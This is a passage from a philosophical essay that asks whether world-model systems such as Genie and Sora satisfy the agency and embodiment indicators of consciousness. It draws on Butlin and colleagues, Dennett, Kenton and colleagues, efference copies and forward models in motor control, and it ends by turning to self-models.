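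Daniel Dennett objected that simulating someone amounts to applying a theory. His example, recounted in the encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory*, was pretending to be a suspension bridge in the wind. What you imagine depends on how much you know about the physics of bridges, and pretending to be another person may likewise depend on knowledge of psychology. Goldman answered that a person can run a mental process similar to someone else's without knowing how it works, which nobody can do with a bridge.

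A network trained on gameplay doesn't start with human decision-making that it could use to predict players. It might learn facts about players and predict them from those facts, as an engineer can predict how a bridge will behave without being a bridge. Or training might build a working copy of the players' decision process inside the network. Step 2 would have much force only in the second case, and it would still matter how good the copy was.

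In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser observes that his calculator seems to calculate and that calculating seems to be thinking, which together imply that the calculator thinks. Most people would deny this, but Hauser finds most of the ways to avoid it unsatisfactory, partly because standards that exclude the calculator can also exclude people. If calculators do think, then thinking in that sense is too common to be a useful sign of consciousness. Agency would have the same problem if it were defined so loosely that any good simulator qualified.

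### Three requirements for agency

Computational functionalism concerns how a system gets from inputs to outputs, so a copy that only matches a player's moves may leave out too much. Players remember earlier levels, decide whether a coin is worth the time and change tactics after dying. Genie learned from 1.6-second stretches of video, and a network could match a player's moves in almost every such stretch without doing any of these things. We need to know what agency consists of to tell whether the copy lacks something essential.

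Butlin and colleagues start from a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. This includes thermostats and even AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, so Butlin's team adds three requirements:

- The system's outputs affect its later inputs. AlexNet fails here, because its label for one picture makes no difference to which picture comes next.
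- The system pursues goals, which typically means that it selects outputs because they will bring it closer to a goal.
- The system learns to produce outputs that serve its goals.

The reason for requiring learning comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an output is an action only if the system produces it because the system itself is sensitive to its benefit. A rat that has learned to press a lever meets this condition, because it presses the lever in response to the food that earlier presses brought. A thermostat and a plant also behave in useful ways but do not meet it, because a designer made the thermostat turn on the heating and the plant's ancestors evolved to grow towards light.

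Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives rewards, typically meets all three requirements. Butlin and colleagues allow that other methods could meet them too. Genie's training had a different objective. In simplified form, the two are:

- prediction: minimize −log p(recorded next frame | past frames, code)
- reinforcement learning: maximize the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

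Here each r is the reward at one step, which depends on what the system itself did earlier.

The two objectives favour different moves when players make mistakes. If a clip shows the player running the fox onto some spikes, a network trained to predict players' moves improves by expecting the fatal step, while one rewarded for keeping the fox alive improves by avoiding it. Karvonen's network, which learned by prediction, likewise seems to have played below its ability when the game so far looked like one between weak players.

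Even if accurate prediction counts as a goal, and training gives Genie feedback on it, Genie never learns from how its outputs affect its later inputs. During training they have no effect, because the next frame comes from the recording whatever Genie predicted. During play, each generated frame joins the history and so affects later inputs, but Genie is no longer learning.

Butlin and colleagues had a similar doubt about PaLM-E, a language model that makes plans for a robot. A separate policy unit carries out the plans. They admit that the whole system is "very naturally described" as an embodied agent. But PaLM-E learned to predict text that people had written, and the policy unit learned to copy people's control of robots. The system never learned from its own successes and failures, so it arguably only imitates planning.

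They find the policy unit harder to judge. It can learn which sequences of inputs go with progress towards a goal, and adjust its outputs to produce them. However, it doesn't learn how its outputs affect its inputs, so it can't choose outputs by predicting which ones will help.

### Five candidates for agency

The table shows how the three requirements apply to parts of Genie and to systems that include it. It treats an added policy as two cases because the result depends on how the policy learned.

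| Candidate | Outputs affect later inputs? | Pursues a goal? | Learns what serves the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Yes, during play | No sign of it | No, it learns to match recordings |
| Discarded encoder | No | No | No, it learns codes that help the decoder |
| Non-player character | Yes, within the generated game | Perhaps | No |
| Genie with a policy that copies an expert | Yes | Arguably only imitates doing so | No |
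| Genie with a policy trained on rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genie with a human user | Yes | Yes, if the user has a goal | Yes, but the user does the learning |

The non-player character is the hardest of these cases. An enemy that chases the fox has an apparent goal, and each of its steps changes the situation it faces next. But the network that moves the enemy also moves the clouds, and it's unclear whether any part of it belongs specifically to the enemy. The enemy also doesn't learn from failing to catch the fox. In the original game, it was probably like Dretske's thermostat, following a rule that a designer wrote. If another person controlled the character, that person learned how to win, but Genie only copied the results.

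A simulator with a longer memory could make this verdict harder to defend. Suppose its training footage showed people getting better at games, and it generated an opponent who fell for a trick twice and then avoided it. To do this reliably, the network would have to track what had worked for the opponent.

A network can learn in this sense without changing its weights. Butlin and colleagues describe a DeepMind agent called AdA that masters new tasks using only its memory of recent observations, although it acquired this ability through reinforcement learning. If a simulated opponent changed tactics because its old ones had failed, even in games unlike the training footage, it would be hard to say how it fell short of Dretske's sensitivity to benefit. Genie's 1.6-second memory is too short for this, but later versions have longer memories.

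Adding a policy to Genie produces an agent only if the policy learned in the right way. The policy that Bruce and colleagues trained for CoinRun learned by copying an expert, so its case is much like PaLM-E's. A policy that learned inside Genie by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the door, would meet all three requirements.

It would be an even better candidate if it could balance competing goals, which is the second half of AE-1. In one proposal that Butlin and colleagues cite, each goal has its own module that scores every possible action, and the system picks the action with the highest total. If the coin module scored jumping 3 and running 1, while the safety module scored jumping −4 and running 0, the fox would run, because running totals 1 and jumping totals −1. If the landing were safe, the safety module might score jumping 0 instead, and the fox would jump.

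In this arrangement, Genie is the agent's environment if the policy just reacts to the frames. If the policy uses Genie to try out moves before choosing one, Genie is part of how the agent decides, and so part of the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly does not count a world model as evidence of goal-directed autonomy unless an agent "actually closes the loop through it".

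A human user also closes a loop with Genie. The user has goals and gradually learns what code 5 does, so the pair includes an agent. But the user's agency doesn't make Genie an agent, just as a driver's agency doesn't make a car one.

### Acting on beliefs

HOT-3 is stricter than AE-1 because it requires a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions. Butlin and colleagues note that any system that meets this part of HOT-3 also meets AE-1. The dynamics model, the encoder and the enemy fail AE-1, so they also fail HOT-3.

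Even a policy trained on rewards might not have the right kind of agency for HOT-3. Butlin and colleagues explain the requirement using a distinction from animal research between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. A rat with a habit presses the lever because pressing has brought food before. A goal-directed rat knows what the lever does and, separately, how much it wants the food. Because it can combine the two, it stops pressing if the food loses its appeal, without first having to learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A policy that maps frames straight to codes resembles the rat with the habit.

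Genie could help build the goal-directed kind of agent. A planner could use the dynamics model to predict where each code leads, while another component scored the results. At a gap, the planner would choose to jump because landing scored higher than falling. If someone reversed the scores, it would immediately step off the ledge instead. Butlin and colleagues suggest that this sort of means-end reasoning may be enough, in this context, for a system to count as having beliefs.

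The planner would still lack the other half of HOT-3, a strong tendency to update those beliefs in line with a monitor that separates reliable perceptions from noise. Genie's published design has no such monitor. The user's picture and the frames Genie generates enter the history in the same form, with nothing to mark which is more reliable.

Butlin and colleagues sketch how an engineer could add a monitoring network that scores how likely each perception is to be real. A second network, which reasons and makes decisions, would weight perceptions by these scores but could not change them. For Genie, the engineer would first have to define "real", since Genie generates every frame after the first. A human user has beliefs and can tell reliable perceptions from noise, but neither ability depends on Genie.

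### Other definitions of agency

Butlin and colleagues call their criteria for agency "relatively minimal", but some definitions require less and others require something different. Dennett's is among the most permissive. He says we take the intentional stance when we predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the physical stance when we predict it from physical facts. For him, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we'd still need physics to explain why a thrown stone follows a curve. Dennett's definition easily includes a simulated enemy that chases the fox.

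Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description says which output follows which input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it. With equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

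where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the descriptions of that type.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds overwhelmingly favoured the device description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, so the route didn't have to be efficient.

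By this standard, an enemy in Genie that takes the shortest path to the fox is probably an agent. Orseau and colleagues also note that the intentional stance can suit a purely reactive system. One network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. One could similarly say that Genie's dynamics model wants to produce realistic frames. But this calculation uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish an agent from a good imitation of one, which makes it a poor guide to consciousness in a system trained on recordings of people.

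The definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) does depend on more than what a system actually does. On this account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it intended 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with 90% probability. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

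0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now let the ice become so slippery that the mouse ends up where it intended only 25% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will aim left. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't adapt if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

A thermostat fails this test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. Genie's finished dynamics model is also fixed. One might count the model and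 its training together as an agent, but that agent's goal would be accurate prediction, which is not what any player wanted.

In *discovering agents*, an online discussion of the paper, a co-author suggests the term "proper agents" for systems whose agency is their own and not merely inherited from the process that made them. A critic there objects that one must first decide what counts as a policy, and that there may be no objectively right answer for something like a spinal reflex. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition by Kenton and colleagues under the name "functional agency" and contrasts it with phenomenal agency, which involves experience, so meeting the definition was not meant to show that a system is conscious.

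Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the critic's point to every part of agency. They say an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system has any one of these properties depends on a choice that the facts don't settle. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless some further principle rules this out as trivial. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

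One can draw Genie's boundary around the dynamics model, an added policy, or both. But if agency depended on an observer's arbitrary choice of boundary, it would be a strange requirement for consciousness, since whether a system has experiences presumably doesn't depend on how someone else describes it. Anyone who uses agency as an indicator therefore needs a theory of consciousness to determine where the boundary goes. AE-1 partly does this by requiring the system itself to learn from feedback.

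The table shows the verdicts that these definitions seem to give.

| Definition | Dynamics model | Enemy that takes the shortest path to the fox | Policy trained on rewards inside Genie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Orseau and colleagues | Depends on which goals the observer considers | Probably an agent | Agent, if it heads for a goal fairly directly |
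| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent only together with its training |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

### Whether Sora is an agent

Sora is a better test of the three-step argument than Genie because it generates a player's moves as well as the game world. The forum post *OpenAI's Sora is an agent* argues that one could make Sora play real games by reading key presses off its predicted video. The prompt "building a house" could set its task. Alternatively, one could give Sora pictures of the start and end of a Super Mario level, have it generate the minute of video between them, and carry out the move shown a tenth of a second into that video.

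The post first called Sora "agent-complete", by analogy with a class of mathematical problems in which a program that solves one can be adapted to solve any other. Commenters objected that "complete" implies handling every task that requires agency. The author then changed the title to the current one, but conceded in the same discussion that the most accurate description would be that Sora "can be transformed into an agent without additional training".

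Turning Sora into a game-playing agent requires a link to a real game, a way to read key presses, and a prompt or picture that sets the goal. Without the link, Sora's outputs have no effect on any game, so if there is an agent here, it is the assembled system rather than Sora alone. Still, the additions are simple, and Sora would do most of the work of choosing moves. Newer systems need even less assembly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how "world-action models" have blurred the boundary between predicting the world and generating actions.

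One commenter asked whether a system that has to be given a task is really an agent. Another replied that people didn't choose their hunger either. The reply is fair, since AE-1 doesn't require a system to invent its own goals. But hunger also affects what an animal learns, because food reinforces whatever the animal did to get it. The prompt "building a house" only determines which players Sora imitates. If the house collapses, Sora doesn't learn from the failure. A third commenter thought the important question was whether Sora chooses actions for their expected consequences and relies little on imitation. This commenter doubted that training for prediction alone had produced this.

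The definition by Kenton and colleagues suggests an experiment in which Sora is connected to a real game, as the post describes, but with the left and right keys swapped. A person would go the wrong way a few times and then compensate. If Sora also began to compensate, using only the recent footage, it would be adapting to a change in what its actions do, and the case for calling the assembled system an agent would be much stronger. If it kept going the wrong way, it would probably just be reproducing what players usually press. A stranger rearrangement of the keys would make a better test, because the training videos may include people coping with reversed controls.

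## Whether predicting the effects of actions counts as embodiment

AE-2, the embodiment condition, looks like the easiest of the four for Genie to meet. It requires a model of how a system's outputs affect its inputs, and the sole function of Genie's dynamics model is to predict what follows an action. Unlike AE-1, AE-2 doesn't seem to require adding a policy.

AE-2 concerns how a system's outputs affect its later inputs. In Genie, the user supplies the action as an input code, and Genie outputs a frame. For the user, the code is an output and the frame is an input, so Genie predicts how the user's outputs affect the user's later inputs. Whether that rules Genie out depends on why anyone thought such a model mattered for consciousness.

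### Having a perspective

Part of the reason comes from the philosopher Susan Hurley, whom Butlin and colleagues quote. She wrote in 1998 that having a perspective partly means that what you perceive "depends systematically on what you do, as well as vice versa", and that it also involves keeping track of this dependence. A security camera on a motorised mount has the dependence but doesn't keep track of it. Its picture changes both when the motor turns and when a lorry drives past, and nothing in the camera distinguishes the two changes.

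Butlin and colleagues explain that an animal's sensory input can change because the world changed, because the animal moved, or because something moved the animal. An animal that moves around has to treat these cases differently. If it keeps track of its own movements and has learned their usual effects, it can predict those effects and attribute other changes to the world. But if the whole scene shifts as it does during movement, and the animal didn't move itself, something has probably moved it. By sorting changes this way, the animal implicitly distinguishes a self, located in a moving body, from its surroundings. Consciousness arguably requires a single point of view on the world, and this is an account of how a body could provide one.

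AE-2 therefore requires that a system use the model "in perception or control", so planning alone isn't enough. AlphaGo searches through possible moves with a model of their consequences, but it has no position in space and no limbs to steer, and its opponent's moves may affect every input it receives. Using Genie to check whether a jump would succeed isn't enough either. A planner that did this might reason about means and ends, as HOT-3 requires, without being embodied.

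Butlin's team also considers systems that predict how video will develop given the system's own outputs. They judge that this isn't enough for the perceptual use they mean, which includes making sense of changes that the outputs don't predict. Genie falls further short, since the actions it receives aren't its own outputs.

### Moving the eye and pushing it

When you look from a lamp to a door, the image of the room sweeps across your retina, but the room seems to stay still. If you close one eye and push very gently on the side of the other through the lid, the image shifts much less, yet the room seems to move. Your eye moves in both cases, but your brain signals the eye muscles to move it only in the first.

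The usual explanation goes back to the 19th-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the parts that process sensation. A comparator then subtracts the predicted effect of the command from what the senses report:

motion attributed to the world = image motion − motion predicted from the command

Suppose the eye turns 10 degrees to the right, so the image shifts 10 degrees to the left (−10). The prediction based on the eye-movement command is also −10, so the difference is zero. *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* gives this result for a voluntary eye movement in a stationary scene. If you push your eye with a finger and the image shifts by −3, there is no command, so the prediction is zero and the comparator attributes the full −3 to the room.

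In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt found evidence for this idea by turning a fly's head upside down, an experiment described in *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020). A fly normally turns to follow its surroundings when they move, but not when its own turning makes them appear to move. With the head inverted, a turn to the left made the scene slide left instead of right. If the fly expected a motion signal of +10 and received −10, the difference was −20 instead of zero. The fly turned further left to follow this apparent movement, which sustained the error, so it kept circling. It had a model of how its outputs affected its inputs, but inverting its head had made that model wrong.

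Touch seems to work in a similar way. Wolpert and Flanagan (2009), in *forward models*, report that a tickle feels weaker when people apply it to themselves. The longer experimenters delay the touch after the person's command, the more it tickles, presumably because the prediction no longer cancels the sensation.

Animals have other ways to detect their own movement, though. Fukutomi and Carlson describe neurons in crayfish that stopped responding to moving objects while the eye was moving, even when an experimenter moved it. The crayfish had no command to copy then, so it must have sensed the movement. A system could therefore distinguish changes caused by its own movement from other changes in its input without an efference copy, and AE-2 doesn't mention one. But the system does need some information about its own movement besides the change it is trying to explain.

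It is less clear why any of this should involve experience. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) treats these circuits as a way to establish the boundary between self and world, and suggests that they may contribute to a sense of control. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, points out that cancelling a predictable signal doesn't explain why other signals come with a feeling. He proposes that a touch is felt when the body reacts to it and a copy of that reaction isn't cancelled. When you move a finger onto an object, the copy of the movement command cancels the copy of the reaction, so you mostly notice the object. When the object hits your resting finger, you notice the feeling in the finger. If Vallortigara is right, a comparator that only subtracts predictions from pictures lacks the bodily reaction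 that feeling depends on, though AE-2 doesn't require one.

### Forward models in motor control

The second use that AE-2 allows is control. *Forward models for physiological motor control* (Miall and Wolpert, 1996) discusses how the brain could use a forward model of the body in planning, control and learning.

Control needs a forward model because feedback is slow. Visual feedback can take about 100 milliseconds to process, according to Wolpert, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction*. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, so a brain that relied on vision alone would always be steering from an old position. A prediction from the command is available immediately, but its errors build up. Wolpert and Flanagan describe the solution as combining the two:

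estimate = prediction + K × (feedback − prediction)

K is the weight given to the feedback. In the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method, it is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the feedback's variances. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the feedback a variance of 3, K is ¼. If the model puts the hand at 20 centimetres and the feedback for the same moment puts it at 24, the best estimate is a quarter of the way from 20 to 24, which is 21.

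People also grip an object harder just as they start to move it, before their sense of touch could have registered the extra load. Artificial systems can use forward models in this way too. Butlin and colleagues cite a 2021 system by Friedrich and colleagues, which combined a forward model with delayed sensory input to estimate its current state. The system used these estimates to control simple virtual limbs. Butlin and colleagues found few other AI systems that clearly used a forward model for a purpose specific to having a body.

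Genie's dynamics model has no late or noisy feedback to correct, because during play it receives no picture to compare with its prediction. The prediction becomes the next frame.

### A comparator without the command

Genie's latent action model comes closer to a comparator, because during training it receives the next frame and has to work out what an action contributed. In the earlier notation, the next frame is o′ = o + q + ε, where q is the controlled agent's effect and ε is the exogenous change. A comparator has a copy of the command, so it can predict q and find the rest by subtraction:

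ε = o′ − o − q

The encoder has only o and o′, which give it the sum q + ε. Suppose a fox slides 10 pixels to the right across some ice. The button may account for all 10 pixels if the player pressed "right", but the ice accounts for them if the player pressed nothing. A copy of the command would distinguish these cases. Without one, any split between the button and the ice adds up correctly, so the encoder can only estimate the split from what usually happens in the videos. The few true actions that Nikulin and colleagues added worked like efference copies, which is why they helped so much.

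The two also have opposite purposes. An animal removes the effect of its own command so that outside events stand out, while the latent action model is trained to extract a command that came from a human player.

Training involves a subtraction much like the comparator's, since the loss measures the difference between the predicted frame and the recorded one. Brains use such errors too, and Wolpert and Flanagan note that these errors can update a forward model through experience. But in Genie the error only adjusts the parameters. It doesn't change how Genie processes the frame, and it is no longer computed after training ends.

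### Using one's own models on other people

Wolpert, Doya and Kawato use a theory of motor control called MOSAIC to propose that the brain could use the same model for one's own movements and for someone else's. So the fact that Genie learned from other people's actions may not settle whether predicting the effects of actions counts as embodiment.

In MOSAIC, the brain has many pairs of models. Each pair consists of a controller, which produces commands, and a predictor, which is a forward model suited to a particular situation. When you lift a teapot without knowing whether it is full, one predictor expects an early lift-off and another a late one. Each receives an efference copy of the command, and the brain gives more weight to the controller whose partner predicted better. Say the "empty" predictor is wrong by 1 centimetre and the "full" predictor by 3. If errors follow a normal distribution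 with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the weight on "empty" is

e^(−1²/2) / (e^(−1²/2) + e^(−3²/2)) = 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.011) ≈ 0.98

When you watch someone else lift a teapot, the controllers produce the commands you would use in that person's position. These commands go only to the predictors, not to your muscles, and the brain compares each prediction with the other person's next movement. The pairs of controller and predictor that predict best show how you would have made the movement you saw.

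Genie could interpret players' actions in a similar way, by trying all eight of its codes to see which best explains a recorded clip. People may interpret one another in much the same way, but this proposal about the brain is speculative. Wolpert and colleagues report preliminary simulations in which MOSAIC learned to swing up a jointed stick by observation and imitation, and they leave aside how to work out a person's posture from what the eyes see.

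If they are right, whether a predictor is a model of oneself depends on where the command came from, whether it also went to the muscles, and whose movement the brain compares with the prediction, rather than on anything in the predictor itself. A person can switch between the arrangement for making their own movements and the one for watching others, while Genie has only ever had the one for watching others.

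### Embodied by mistake

A functionalist might object that ownership shouldn't matter, because if consciousness depends on computation, the origin of a number should make no difference. The dynamics model does the same calculation with code 5 whether an engineer typed it or a robot's control system issued it.

Butlin and colleagues seem to support this objection. They state their conditions "narrowly", meaning without reference to anything outside the system. Suppose a robot's camera has failed and is playing an old recording that, by coincidence, matches every turn of the robot's head. The robot performs the same computations as one with a working camera, so a computational functionalist has to treat the two alike. Butlin and colleagues accept this, so on their account a system can meet AE-2 if it has the right kind of model and uses it in the right way, even if its outputs don't affect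 its inputs. Such a system would, in a sense, misrepresent itself as embodied.

But the narrow formulation removes only facts about the outside world. The unlucky robot still has a part that issues commands, a part that predicts their effects, and a part that uses the predictions to interpret its sensory input. These are facts about its internal organisation, and Genie has only the predicting part. The objection is right that the dynamics model would do the same calculation inside a robot, but the robot as a whole would do more.

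Like Genie's dynamics model, the brain's forward models predict the effects of commands but don't issue them. Many researchers place these forward models in the cerebellum, which receives copies of commands from elsewhere in the brain. We don't say that a cerebellum on its own has a perspective, because it contributes to one only as part of an animal that acts and senses. Genie's dynamics model is like a forward model without the rest of the animal. Its user doesn't supply the missing parts, because the user's brain already has its own forward models and treats Genie as the world.

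To make the robot's mistake, Genie would have to represent the code as something it had sent, predict what it would sense as a result, and compare that prediction with an input received by a separate route. The comparison would then have to affect what it perceived or did. Genie makes a prediction, but it only receives the code and doesn't represent it as something it sent. It may have absorbed the players' habits, but that wouldn't meet this requirement, because expecting a jump is different from ordering one.

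A simulator could conceivably meet AE-2 by mistake. Suppose engineers gave it a network that chose codes but forgot to connect the network to the controls, and a user happened to choose the same codes every time. The network issues code 5, the user also types 5, and the fox jumps. If another part of the system predicted each frame from the network's code and checked the result, the system would operate as though it controlled the fox. The first time the user typed a different code, the system would register the difference as something that had happened to its fox. Genie couldn't make this error without such additions, so the possibility of mistaken embodiment doesn't support the claim that Genie meets AE-2.

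### Frames that return as inputs

Genie has its own feedback loop during play, because the frames it generates are added to its history. This might count as embodiment under a loose enough criterion. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses an indicator called "sensory control", which a system meets if its inputs change in systematic and predictable ways as a result of its own actions. Genie meets it if generating a frame is an action and the history is a sensory input.

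It doesn't meet AE-2 in this way. The frame that returns is the one that Genie just produced, so the contingency is simply

next frame in the history = last frame generated

Apart from the user's starting picture, the history contains no changes from outside Genie. Genie therefore has no outside changes to separate from its own effects, and nothing to learn about this relation.

Genie's output can affect which code the user chooses next. If it draws a gap in front of the fox, the user will probably choose the code for a jump. The dynamics model may have learned something about this effect by picking up the players' habits. To satisfy AE-2, it would have to use this knowledge, for example by drawing a gap to get the user to choose a jump. Nothing in training would have encouraged this, because the model's predictions never affected its later inputs.

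Engineers could instead train a simulator on its own generated frames, so that it learned to correct small errors before they accumulated. This would be a kind of control, and I would be less confident that such a simulator did not model the effects of its outputs. But it would be keeping a picture stable, with no body or viewpoint whose movements it had to distinguish from events in the world.

### A program in the user's place

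The user could be replaced with a program that receives each frame and picks a code. If we count the program and Genie as one system, the codes are that system's own commands and the frames are its own inputs. The system also contains a very good model of how the codes affect the frames.

The trouble is that the model is too good. The dynamics model generates the frame that the program sees, so prediction and sensation are the same picture, and a comparator would always find

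frame received − frame predicted = 0

A second run might give a different picture, but only because of randomness inside the system. The dynamics model can't be wrong about a world it generates, so it can't help the program detect that something other than what it predicted has happened.

The result changes if the program has its own smaller forward model. Genie is then the program's environment, and the program's predictions about it can be wrong. If the program picks the code for "right" and the fox flies left, it might conclude that an enemy hit the fox. Since a virtual body may be enough for AE-2, this program could meet it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also includes simulated systems in its definition of embodiment, provided they are autonomous and in feedback with an environment.

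Whether training would produce such a forward model depends on the world the agent is trained in. The simulated rodent that Butlin's team examined had a body with 38 degrees of freedom, but nothing in its surroundings changed by itself, and it may have needed only a set of standard movements. The team thought AdA, the DeepMind agent that adapts to new tasks, might be a better candidate despite its simpler avatar, because it was trained partly to predict what came next from sequences of its inputs and outputs. A program trained among Genie's enemies and moving platforms would benefit more than the rodent from separating its own effects from other changes.

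### A robot that steers by latent actions

A robot has a world that it didn't generate. Researchers already train latent action models for robotics, and one could use such a model to build a robot in six steps:

1. A latent action model learns codes from videos of people using their hands.
2. Engineers work out which motor command has the effect of each code.
3. A policy picks a code, the arm moves, and a camera records the result.
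4. The forward model receives the code that the policy picked and predicts the camera's picture.
5. The robot compares the two pictures and uses the difference to correct its arm or to detect that something else moved.
6. The differences also adjust the forward model.

After the first step, the contingencies are about human hands. The second step connects them to the robot's motors, but the robot doesn't use them yet. At the third step, the robot's outputs affect its inputs. A robot could work quite well without going further.

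PaLM-E's policy unit is roughly at this stage. Butlin and colleagues imagine it pushing a block east and seeing the block slide north. The unit might correct the push by comparing earlier pictures with later ones, but not by comparing its commands with their results. The fourth step adds a prediction from the robot's own command. By itself, this is only video prediction, which Butlin's team considers insufficient.

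The contingencies become the robot's own at the fifth step, when the forward model works from a command the robot issued, the camera provides an independent check, and the result affects what the robot perceives or does. It doesn't matter that the model began with other people's hands. If MOSAIC is correct, human brains reuse models in the opposite direction, using models of one's own movements to interpret other people's.

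AE-2 doesn't clearly require the sixth step, but without it the robot might be badly wrong about its body. Suppose its arm is twice as long as a human arm, so that when its model predicts a command will move the hand 10 centimetres, the hand moves 20. The robot would always attribute the extra 10 centimetres to an outside push, much as the fly with the inverted head kept mistaking its own turning for movement of its surroundings. The sixth step would correct the robot's model of its arm, but on the narrow formulation the robot would be embodied even without that correction.

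Skilful movement wouldn't show that a robot had reached the fifth step. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, simulated a simple body whose movements affected its own sensors. The successful controllers tended to adjust their behaviour to control these self-caused inputs, instead of predicting them and filtering them out. Some depended on the inputs to do the task.

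Fukutomi and Carlson describe a better test, in which physiologists either move an animal's sense organ themselves, so that it moves without a command, or paralyse the muscles, so that a command produces no movement. With the robot, an experimenter could push the arm while the motors were idle, then lock the arm while the policy issued a command. In the second case the camera's picture wouldn't change, so a robot that relied only on pictures would react as if it had sent no command. A robot that predicted the effects of its commands would detect that the expected movement hadn't happened.

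### Mastery of sensorimotor contingencies

Some theories make the relation between movement and sensation more central than AE-2 does. According to *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025), Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë introduced the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the ways sensation depends on movement, and located conscious experience in the organism's interaction with its environment rather than inside the organism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness into five levels by the kind of organisation that is critical in each. Theories like O'Regan and Noë's belong to the fifth level, where the relevant system includes both organism and environment.

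One indicator at this level is mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, for which Chandaria and colleagues name three kinds of evidence. The system should anticipate how its actions will change its sensory input, be surprised when the usual relation fails, and tell things apart by practical knowledge of how they respond to its actions. The teapot is an example of the third, since you can tell whether it is full by lifting it. The table applies these criteria to the cases above.

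| System | Anticipates the effects of its own actions | Surprised when they fail | Tells things apart by interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie with a human user | No, the actions are the user's | No, it receives no independent frame | No |
| Genie and a program, counted as one system | Yes | No, its predictions can't fail | No sign of it |
| Program with its own forward model, inside Genie | Yes | Yes, if it checks its predictions | Possibly, with Genie's objects |
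| Robot at the fifth step | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if it has models for different objects |

Chandaria's team treats these indicators as features that should raise one's credence that a system is conscious, assuming that a theory of this type is true, rather than as necessary conditions. The indicators also describe a relation between a system and its surroundings, so examining the system alone can't establish whether they are met. That conflicts with the narrow formulation. The robot with the broken camera meets AE-2 by coincidence, but it isn't actually coupled to its surroundings, so on these theories it lacks something essential.

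The case for the program inside Genie is less certain. Chandaria and colleagues write that a simulation "may not suffice", because its constraints are programmed parameters without the direct causal force of physical ones. Genie's network learned its obstacles from video rather than having them programmed as parameters, but a wall still stops the fox only because the model generates frames in which it does. Another of their indicators is a history of interaction that has shaped the system's abilities, as opposed to training on a fixed set of data. The robot would start to build such a history at the sixth step, when its own movements began to change what it had learned from people's hands.

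## Whether a model of an agent can be a model of oneself

The robot in the last example began with a model of people's hands and ended with a model of its own arm. A simulator that models players might likewise be partway to modelling itself. This possibility matters most for AST-1, which requires a model of the system's own attention. Some neuroscientists think the brain uses much the same mechanisms to represent its own actions and attention as it does to represent other people's. If so, a network that has learned to model players might need only a small addition to model itself.

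### Three requirements on a self-model

A self-model must be about the system that has it, the system must use it to regulate itself, and the system must treat it as being about itself. A phone's estimate of its remaining battery charge meets the first two requirements, because the estimate is about the phone and the phone dims its screen when the estimate is low.

The first two can hold without the third. Suppose a doctor adjusts the medication of anonymous patient 14 without knowing that the file is her own. Her beliefs about patient 14 are about her, and she uses them to regulate her own body. But because she doesn't know that she is the patient, she might decide that patient 14 is too drowsy to drive and still drive home herself.

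The best-known example of this kind of ignorance comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, but he never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he straightened the sack in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but until he knew he was that shopper, the belief only made him keep looking.

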